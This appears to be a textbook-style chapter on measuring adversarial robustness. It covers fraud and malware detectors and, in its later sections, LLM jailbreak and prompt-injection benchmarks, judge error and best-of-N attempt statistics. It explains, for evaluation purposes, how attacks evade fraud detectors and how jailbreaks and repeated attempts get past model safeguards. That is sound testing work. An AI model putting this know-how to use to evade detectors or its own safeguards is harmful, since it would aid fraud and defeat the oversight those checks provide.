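The version with the lowest MalGuise success rate, 3%, caught 32 to 44 percentage points less unaltered malware than the undefended detector. Suppose the undefended detector catches 90% of unaltered malware and loses 13% of that under attack. It still catches about 78%. A version that catches 58% and loses 3% of that under attack still catches about 56%, so it misses about twice as much malware as the undefended detector. A version trained on altered copies of only the newest malware was a much better compromise. MalGuise succeeded against it 5% of the time, and it caught at most 4 points less unaltered malware than the undefended detector.

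## Testing fraud detectors and other models of tabular data

Banks and lenders rely on models of tabular data, which is data in rows and columns like a spreadsheet. Each row might be a card payment or a loan application, and each column is a field such as the amount or the applicant's age. As with spam, the adversarial error is a false negative rate, here the share of altered frauds that the detector passes as legitimate. Five differences from images change what counts as a successful attack:

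| Difference from images | What a successful attack has to do |
|---|---|
| Fraud is rare | Get a fraud passed that the detector would have caught, which overall accuracy barely registers |
| The decision threshold is low | Push the score below the detector's real threshold, not just below 0.5 |
| Values must be legal | Produce a record that the payment system would accept |
| Some fields are out of reach | Change only the fields that the attacker controls |
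| A person may review the transaction | Avoid the review or get past the reviewer |

### Rare frauds and low thresholds

In a public dataset of card payments by Europeans, 492 of the 284,807 transactions (0.17%) are frauds, so a detector that labels every transaction legitimate is more than 99.8% accurate. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, attacked a detector trained on these payments. The attack left its accuracy at 0.99 but cut its recall, the share of frauds it caught, from 0.92 to 0.56.

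Because fraud is rare, testers also have few cases of it to work with. For *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) sampled a tenth of the same collection and tested on a fifth of that sample, which left only about ten frauds. Their results on this data varied widely between runs, even without an attack.

A model trained mostly on legitimate transactions gives low scores to nearly everything, including many frauds. Developers therefore set the decision threshold far below 0.5. Some instead set it by how many transactions staff can review. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, assumed that a bank's staff can inspect about 1% of each month's transactions, so they flagged the 1% with the highest scores. Under that rule, the score an attacker has to reach depends on the scores of the other transactions that month.

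### An attack that stopped at 0.5

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony showed how much the threshold matters. They used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications with 20 fields each, and treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds.

They trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, and chose a threshold of 0.192 for flagging an application as risky. On the data they used to choose the threshold, the model caught 38.1% of the risky applications at the default threshold and 95.2% at the new one. The new threshold also produced more false alarms. On the test set, the model flagged 82 of the risky applications, about 91%, but more than half of the applications it flagged were good.

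The researchers attacked those 82 applications with three methods from a standard software library: the Boundary Attack described earlier; HopSkipJump, which also needs only the model's decisions; and ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores. Without modification, all three had a success rate of 0%.

The cause was the library's built-in threshold of 0.5, because the detector flagged any application scoring above 0.192. An application with a score of 0.275 already counted as accepted under the library's threshold, so the attack made no changes. For an application with a score of 0.70, the attack could stop as soon as the score dropped below 0.5, even if the detector would still flag it. When the researchers gave the attacks the detector's real threshold, all three succeeded on all 82 applications.

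ZOO needed a new objective as well. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing, and the penalty has to reach zero at the right score. With p for the model's fraud score, the two versions are:

old penalty = max( log p − log(1 − p), 0 )

new penalty = max( p − 0.192, 0 )

At a score of 0.4, the old penalty is already zero, while the new one is 0.208 and keeps pushing the score down.

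A tester who trusted the 0% would have reported a perfectly robust detector when the true adversarial error was 100%. Some of the successful changes were tiny. In one, ZOO changed only one field, the applicant's checking account status, and the score fell from 0.275 to 0.127.

### Keeping the records legal

Fixing the threshold revealed that many of the altered values were impossible. The share was 87.0% for HopSkipJump, 47.6% for the Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO. An attack designed for pixels treats every field as a number that can change freely, so it may set a yes/no field to 0.4 or make a count negative. Categories are a particular problem because models usually store each one as a row of zeros with a single 1. Visa might be (1, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1), but an attack can produce (0.6, 0.4), which is neither.

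Cartella and colleagues corrected the values whenever the attack changed a record, by rounding whole-number fields, raising negative values to zero where necessary and keeping only the largest entry in each category. This removed the illegal values, and all three attacks still succeeded every time.

It matters that they made these corrections during the attack. A tester could instead let the attack run freely and throw out the illegal records at the end, but this can make a fragile model look safe. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on loans from the US lender Lending Club, where some fields depend on others. The monthly instalment, for example, has to match the loan amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

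instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack cuts the amount to $9,000, it also has to cut the instalment to $298.93, or the record will be inconsistent.

The researchers used the same model and the same budget throughout, and counted the legal records on which the model's decision changed, averaged over three runs:

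| How the test enforced the rules | Changed decisions on legal records |
|---|---|
| Discard illegal records after the attack | 3.7 |
| Recalculate the instalment at every step | 2,071.0 |
| Recalculate it and freeze the fields a borrower can't edit | 2,832.3 |

The last row looks odd, because an attacker with fewer options should not do better. The difference arises because recalculating the instalment left other rules unenforced, so about a quarter of the changed decisions in the middle row came from records that were still illegal. If those are included, both rows total about 2,830. Freezing the fields stopped the attack from breaking the remaining rules but did not make it stronger.

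These counts include every change of decision, including those from "approve" to "reject", so they are not false negative rates. But the gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 is far too large to come from counting changes in both directions.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar effect in a network intrusion detector. Unconstrained HopSkipJump made all 737 records of malicious traffic pass as harmless, but the altered records contained impossible values. In one unconstrained run, category entries that should have been 0 or 1 reached 247,739. When the researchers corrected the records after the attack, the success rate was 48.3%. That figure understated the danger, because A2PM, an attack that takes each field's legal values into account from the start, succeeded 84.5% of the time.

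### Fields the attacker can't change

A borrower can lie about income but can't change a credit bureau's records, so Cartella and colleagues did not let their attacks change four fields: credit history, age, personal status and sex, and other debtors or guarantors. The attacks still succeeded on all 82 applications.

In other data, the restriction makes a big difference. Zeng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on IEEE-CIS, a collection of online payments. The attack changed an average of 93.7 decisions when it had to use legal values, but only 4.3 when the researchers also froze the fields that a fraudster can't edit. The more a detector relies on fixed fields, the better they protect it. Since the tester decides which fields count as fixed, the threat model should list them.

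An attacker can only partly control many fields, because the bank computes them from a customer's history. For example, a detector may use the number of payments on a card in the past day or the average amount in the past month. Carminati and colleagues point out that an attack on these computed values may produce a combination that no real transaction could cause. In their tests, the attacker could freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer.

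Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, developed a way to update the computed fields after each change. Some updates are simple. If a card's spending in the past hour is 1,200, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 lowers the sum to 1,150. The update is harder when a payment moves to another time, because different past payments then fall within the hour. Recomputing everything exactly was too slow, so they estimated these values with look-up tables and small prediction models.

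They tested the method on real card payments, with a detector that caught 58% of frauds at a false positive rate of 1%. With help from experts, they assigned each kind of change a cost in points: 4 for faking a location, up to 26 for changing the amount and 49 for switching to a whole new card. Depending on the attacker's budget, even random search succeeded on about 20% to 80% of the frauds. Its success rate jumped once the budget covered a new card number or a whole new card.

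An attack might succeed on an estimated value that the real system would never compute. A tester can guard against this by recomputing the fields exactly, but only for successful attacks, which takes much less work than doing so at every step.

### When a person reviews the transaction

Banks often send suspicious transactions to a human investigator. An attacker may therefore want to avoid changing the fields that investigators look at, even if this means larger changes to other fields.

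Cartella and colleagues assumed that an investigator would check 10 of the 20 fields in a loan application, including the purpose and the amount. They then replaced the usual distance with one that makes changes to those fields expensive. If v is a field's importance to the model, from 0 to 1, the distance multiplies a change by:

- α + βv if investigators check the field
- β(1 − v) if they don't

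Here α and β are weights that the tester chooses. With both at 0.5 and an importance of 0.8, a change to a checked field counts as 0.9 and the same change to an unchecked one counts as 0.1. The attack therefore tends to change fields that matter to the model but that nobody checks.

With this distance, the Boundary Attack changed 214 checked fields across the 82 applications, down from 592, or fewer than three per application instead of about seven. ZOO changed only 159 even with the ordinary distance, so the choice of attack mattered more than the distance.

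The researchers call the resulting attacks imperceptible, but they report no test in which people reviewed the altered applications. The field counts are indirect evidence at best. An investigator might miss three changed fields or notice a single strange one. To measure this, a tester would have to mix altered and unaltered applications and give them to real investigators. The share of frauds that get through the whole system is then:

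share passed automatically + share flagged × share of flagged frauds that investigators approve

### From 82 out of 82 to 6 out of 44

Cartella and colleagues also tried their methods on a live system, whose purpose they kept secret for security reasons. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them. The live system gave 35 a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 without a human check, a success rate of 13.6%, compared with 100% in the laboratory.

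The two tests had different threat models. In the laboratory, the attack could query the model it was trying to fool until it succeeded. In the live test, the researchers prepared the transactions on a substitute model and relied on transfer. Their attacks also stopped just below the substitute's threshold, which makes transfer less likely, and the researchers suggest aiming for a lower score next time. The live system also handled a different task with different data, so it may have been harder to fool. The study does not show how much each of these differences contributed.

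The 13.6% is also imprecise, as an earlier section showed, because it comes from only 44 transactions. The researchers don't say what happened to the other 38. If human investigators had approved a quarter of them, about 35% of the frauds would have got through in total.

Even a 13.6% success rate may be enough for a fraudster who can try again. If attempts were independent, five would give about a 52% chance of at least one success. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and a bank may block an account after the first failure.

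The German Credit data is a poor substitute for fraud data. Rejected applications make up 30% of it, whereas frauds are often well below 1% of transactions. The original label is also less likely to stay correct when the input changes. A payment with a stolen card is a fraud whatever the amount, but a risky applicant who asks for a smaller loan may have become a safe one. Some of the 82 "successes" could therefore be correct decisions about changed applications. The researchers report similar results on the IEEE-CIS payments and on an internal dataset, which helps, but they give no figures for either.

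### Transfer between card fraud models

Fraudsters seldom have a copy of the bank's model, so transfer matters more here than in most image tests. Fok and colleagues attacked logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method, moving every field by 2.2. They gave the 36 examples that fooled it to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest misclassified 34 of them, or 94%, although it caught about 95% of unaltered frauds.

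This shows that examples made for one kind of model can fool a very different one. But the 94% covers only examples that had already fooled the first model, and both models learned from the same data. A fraudster would normally have to use other data.

Lacking a bank's training data may not hinder attackers much. Carminati and colleagues simulated attackers who trained a substitute model on older transactions from the same bank. Their evasion rates against a random forest were 60% to 63%. Attackers with the bank's training data did no better, at 57% to 59%.

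The changes in *Foe for Fraud* are hard to interpret. To protect customers, the published data replaces most of the original fields with 28 mixtures of them, so outsiders can't tell whether an altered mixture corresponds to any possible payment. A budget of 2.2 also matters much more in some fields than in others. In one example, the attack lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53, which nobody would notice, but moved one of the mixtures from about 0 to −2.2.

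The attack also seems to have a fault. Recall fell to 0.56 at a budget of 2.2 and stayed there at larger budgets. Logistic regression is linear, so its recall should eventually fall to zero as the budget grows. Fok and colleagues suggest that large changes make the frauds unrealistic, but this can't explain the plateau. One possible cause is gradient masking, which would occur if the model's scores for some frauds rounded to exactly 1. Whatever the cause, the model's true error at this budget is probably higher than the reported 44%, although real fraudsters could not make all of these changes.

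### A measure that needs no labels

Banks often don't know for weeks whether a transaction was fraudulent. Silva and colleagues' testing tool, AURORA, includes a measure that doesn't need this information. They call it the "misclassification rate", but it is the share of changed answers described earlier.

In the intrusion test, the misclassification rate was a good substitute for the adversarial error, as expected for a model that classified 99.3% of the unaltered records correctly. Under unconstrained HopSkipJump, the misclassification rate was 81.8% and the adversarial error was 81.2%.

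The measure would work less well for a typical fraud detector. More than half of the applications that the German Credit model flagged were false alarms. If an attack got one of those accepted, the model's answer would change, but no fraud would have got through. A tester without labels can at least ignore changes from "legitimate" to "fraud", which don't help a fraudster.

AURORA also discounts attacks that produce implausible records. It measures the distance between the original and altered records and compares it with a limit T based on the data. If x is the amount by which the distance exceeds T, the tool multiplies the success rate by a weight w:

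- w = 1 if x = 0
- w = 1 − 0.9x/T if x is above 0 but no more than T
- w = T / (20x − 10T) if x is more than T

The HopSkipJump attack that succeeded on all 737 malicious records had a distance of 145.6, against a limit of 4.02. This gives a weight of about 0.0014, which reduces the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.14%.

The discount correctly removes nearly all the credit for impossible records, but the result is no longer a proportion, and a low figure is easy to mistake for robustness. AURORA combines its measures into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The same intrusion detector scored 83 under the unconstrained attacks and 65 under attacks that produced legal records. Both scores are averages over several attacks, including one that never succeeded. The score under the legal attacks was 13 when only the most effective ones were counted. Silva and colleagues warn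 that a user who chose unsuitable attacks could wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Running a stronger legal attack is a better remedy than the discount, because an illegal record is not evidence for or against a model.

### Counting money instead of errors

An error count gives a missed fraudulent payment of $15 the same weight as one of $2,000. It also includes attacks that no fraudster would attempt because they cost more than they earn.

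In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) propose replacing the perturbation budget with the attacker's costs, much as the 2004 game between filter and spammer did. For online payments, they estimate that faking the device type costs $0.10, registering a new email address costs $0.20 and buying another stolen card costs $20. The attacker's profit is the payment amount minus these costs.

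Suppose a tester uses those prices to attack two detectors with the same five frauds. The table gives the cheapest disguise that gets each fraud past the detector:

| Payment | Disguise that fools detector A | Disguise that fools detector B |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | New card, $20 | None |
| $40 | New device, $0.10 | None |
| $60 | New device and email, $0.30 | None |
| $500 | New card, $20 | None |
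| $2,000 | None | New device, $0.10 |

Detector A fails on four of the five frauds, an adversarial error of 80%, and detector B fails on one, an error of 20%. But no fraudster would spend $20 to steal $15, so only three of A's failures would lose money, for a total of $40 + $60 + $500 = $600. B's one failure would lose $2,000. B would therefore lose more than three times as much money as A, even though its error is a quarter of A's.

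As a formula, let gᵢ be the amount of fraud i and cᵢ the cost of the cheapest disguise that gets it past the detector, with cᵢ infinite if no disguise works. Then:

money lost = Σᵢ gᵢ · 1{ cᵢ < gᵢ }

Dividing by the total attempted fraud ($2,615 in the example) gives a cost-weighted error of 23% for A and 76% for B. A bank would also add the cost of investigating false alarms.

Carminati and colleagues measured the money directly. They took real bank transfers and added synthetic frauds that they had designed with banking experts. In each scenario, the simulated attacker planned 1,600 fraudulent transfers but held back any that a substitute detector flagged. The table shows three results against a random forest:

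| Attacker's knowledge | Size of each transfer | Evasion rate | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | €2,500 | 63% | €650,507 |
| Little | €15,000 | 62% | €8,081,496 |
| Full | €15,000 | 100% | €7,697,218 |

The first two evasion rates are almost identical, but the losses differ by a factor of 12. Larger transfers account for a factor of six. The rest comes from more transfers getting through, about 260 with small transfers and 539 with large ones, judging by the amounts stolen. The evasion rate doesn't reflect this difference because it is an average over victims, so a victim with one attempted transfer counts as much as a victim with twenty. Only about 28% of all the small transfers the attacker attempted got through.

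The attacker with full knowledge evaded detection every time but stole slightly less than the attacker with little knowledge. The fully informed attacker had an exact copy of the detector and made only the transfers that were certain to pass, about 515. The less informed attacker made about 1,115, and enough of them passed to bring in more money. So the attack with the highest evasion rate is not necessarily the one that loses the bank the most money.

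The loss figures are probably too high, because they include every missed transfer even if the bank caught another one from the same account. When the attacker made small transfers, the bank detected fraud against 93% of the victims, and it would presumably have frozen many of those accounts before the attacker finished.

Requiring an attack to be profitable can greatly reduce its success rate. When Kireev and colleagues attacked detectors of automated Twitter accounts, the success rate was 87% with unlimited spending but only 21.6% when each attack had to be profitable. The second figure depends on the crude assumption that an account is worth one dollar per follower. For the online payments, a budget of $10 gave a success rate of 45%. That budget doesn't cover a new card, so all of these successes came from changes costing at most 30 cents.

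They also found that training a model to resist any attack up to a fixed cost, treating every example as equally important, can increase the attacker's profit. On home loan applications, some models trained this way let the attacker make a larger average profit than an undefended model did. Training that gave more protection to the most valuable targets worked better against attackers who cared about profit.

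For some kinds of fraud, the attacker's gain is the natural measure. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) studies companies that falsify their accounts. In about half of the company years it examined, a company could inflate its earnings by as much as 200% while its fraud risk score fell by an average of 15%. A lower score doesn't necessarily bring a company below a regulator's threshold, and auditors would still check the accounts.

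Measures based on money are not yet standard. Zeng and colleagues used a fixed budget in 2026 and left attackers' costs and profits to future work. One difficulty is that testers have to guess what fraudsters pay. Kireev and colleagues point out that a low estimate is enough for a defender, because a detector that withstands attackers who pay little for disguises also withstands attackers who have to pay more for them.

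## Testing language models, where each error must be judged

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so a program can compare its answer with the right one. Some tests of language models, including AdvGLUE, work the same way. But people mostly use language models to write free text, which has no list of right answers, so someone has to read each response and decide whether it is an error.

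The most common test of this kind uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something its developer forbids, such as helping with a crime. The tester starts with harmful requests P₁ to Pₙ and alters each one to get P′₁ to P′ₙ. Write L(P) for the model's response to a prompt. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads the response and returns J = 1 if it breaks the rules and J = 0 if it doesn't. Then:

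baseline rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ J( L(Pᵢ) )

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ J( L(P′ᵢ) )

The baseline rate takes the place of clean error, and the attack success rate that of adversarial error, because, despite its name, it includes requests that the model would have answered without an attack. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on both, so a tester should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

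The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Models in that study had answered 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by answering. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

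### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 on each of 11 subjects, first unaltered and then in versions altered by known attacks. The same judge assessed both sets of responses. The results cover 11 attacks because the judge could not handle the twelfth.

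The table gives the share of responses the judge marked unsafe, averaged over the eight models, for four of the subjects and overall. Maple and colleagues call the difference the "resilience gap".

| Subject | Unaltered requests | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
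| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The attacks had the largest effect on the subjects that models refuse most reliably when asked plainly. Role-play and template attacks had an average success rate of 35.7%, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks based on unusual encodings or small changes to the text.

The baseline figures for single subjects come from few responses. Each subject has 24 requests, which eight models answered, giving 192 baseline responses, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents only three responses. Maple and colleagues also kept only requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and then favoured those that most of the 12 had handled safely, so the rates don't show how often a typical harmful request succeeds.

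Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning that they gave unsafe responses less often when attacked than when not. This can't happen with adversarial error, which takes the worst attack for each request, but the benchmark averages over the attacks. The 18.65% is therefore the average success rate of the eleven attacks, and an attacker who could try all of them on each request would probably do much better.

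Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons for the negative gaps. The models may have recognised the attacks, or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have misread the responses. Only the first would indicate robustness, and the results can't show which of these reasons apply.

### When the judge is wrong

In the benchmark, a group of language models scores each response from 0 to 2 on two questions: whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and whether it gives the user practical help with the act. For most subjects, a 2 on either question makes the response unsafe, so a response that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions for it still counts as an error.

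The researchers checked the judge by labelling 859 responses by hand. Nine people labelled the first 40 and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, and one person labelled each of the rest. The judge classified 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such mistakes change a success rate. If a is the true rate, t the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then on average:

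measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

A tester who knows t and f can rearrange this to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the benchmark's 18.65%, with t = 83.6% and f = 37.9%, this gives −42%, which is impossible. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, even from a perfectly safe model. Its error rates must have been different on the benchmark's own responses. One likely reason is that those included more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Correcting the 18.65% would require the judge's error rates on those responses.

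A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A tester therefore needs both of the judge's error rates for each model, not just its overall accuracy.

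### A Coin Flip for Safety

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues measured how often judges are wrong about responses to attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four models with downloadable weights, both directly and through four kinds of attack. A first automatic judge picked out the responses that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

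People rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 apparent successes as harmful, so the rest were false alarms. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On responses to the unaltered requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Moving a judge's threshold didn't solve the problem. Combining several judges didn't either, because they often gave the same wrong answer.

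These accuracies apply only to responses that the first judge had flagged. Most responses to a harmful request are plain refusals, which judges probably classify well, so the judges' accuracy on all responses should be much higher than 50%. But flagged responses count as successful attacks, so mistakes about them directly affect the attack success rate.

Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. The corrected rates may be too low, since nobody labelled the responses that the first judge passed as safe, some of which may have been harmful.

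They also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are really harmful, one flagged response is poor evidence that the attack worked. With ten, the chance that at least one is harmful would be about 92% if the judge's mistakes were independent. Mistakes about the same request probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely lower.

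### When the verdict changes between runs

A language model's output is partly random, and the "temperature" setting controls how random. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, and a judge that is itself a language model can give different verdicts on the same response.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, ran four attacks on five models with downloadable weights, using two language models as judges. They repeated the judgment on each attack up to ten times and counted a success only if every judgment was "harmful". Going from one judgment to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

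With the judge's temperature at zero, the success rate was the same with ten checks as with one, so the fall seen with more checks came from randomness in the judge, not from changes in the model's responses. With ten checks, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 32%.

Monteuuis and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that a single check overstates an attack's success. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row also throws out real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 35% of the time. The study had no human labels to show which count was closer to the truth. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable, but they can still be repeatedly wrong.

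The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. The paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If there were 10 prompts, with five runs each, a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

### Counting many attempts

An attacker usually needs only one success, so many studies give the attack several attempts at each request and count the request as broken if any of them works. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

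chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one over 100 attempts is 63%. The judge's false alarms compound in the same way. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe ones. Over 50 attempts, the reported attack success rate would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

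Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that ignored the number of attempts. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, and concluded that the new attack was better. But the new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the older attack had one.

They also tested repetition without any attack by sending each of the 160 requests from the earlier study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 50 times. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. Both figures may include false alarms. A tester who allows an attack 50 attempts should therefore compare it with 50 attempts at the unaltered request.

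Real attempts aren't independent in the way the simple formula assumes, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. If request i has its own chance pᵢ, the success rate within k attempts is:

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but the success rate after 100 attempts is about 43%, compared with 63% if every request had a 1% chance, and it can never go above 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of attempts to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests, then uses that estimate to predict the success rate for a much larger number of attempts.

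### Reading a developer's figures

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 by number of attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The attack succeeds if the model follows them. The first two columns of figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the last is calculated by applying the simple formula to the first.

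| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The relevant column depends on the threat model. The 0.2% applies to an attacker with one attempt, while the 2.0% is a better guide if the attacker can keep trying. Neither figure measures the rate for 1,000 attempts. Both models did better over 15 attempts than the simple formula predicts, which suggests that successful attacks were concentrated in the easier cases.

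The pattern is clearer in older results with more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the one-attempt rate would imply 38% success with ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99% with 100, which is far too high.

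A measured rate of zero is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate for scenarios like these could be as high as about 2.3%.

### Which comparisons are sound

Two published rates are comparable if the tests differed only in what the reader wants to compare. A comparison of two models should use the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and safeguards, and the judge should be equally accurate on both. The rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8 nearly meet these conditions, because they come from the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on that benchmark was 20.0% within 15 attempts, a gap too large for small differences in judging to explain.

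One model's results can differ enormously between tests. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in a browser test, compared with 0.5% on the benchmark above. Extra safeguards cut the browser rate to 0.5%. Comparing the two browser rates is a fair way to measure the effect of the safeguards, but neither should be compared with another developer's result unless the other test used the same scenarios. OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.5 is even harder to compare, because it covers only known attacks and a higher score means a more robust model.

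The first MLCommons benchmark, version 0.5, reported an average gap of 19.8 points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

Comparisons between attacks on the same model are safer, but the judge's mistakes can still make them wrong. Human labels collected by Schwinn and colleagues reversed a ranking of attacks. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that rankings are safe because theirs stayed the same however many times they repeated the check. The human labels are better evidence, because repeating a check with the same judge can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

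Testers can reduce the problem by checking apparent successes a second time, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did for attacks using 7,826 harmful requests. The second check removes false alarms but doesn't find harmful responses that the first judge missed, so testers should also have people label a random sample of the responses the first judge marked as harmless.

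Researchers can also report what a successful attack costs, much as the fraud studies did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. With this measure, nobody has to choose a number of attempts in advance, but someone still has to judge whether each attack worked.
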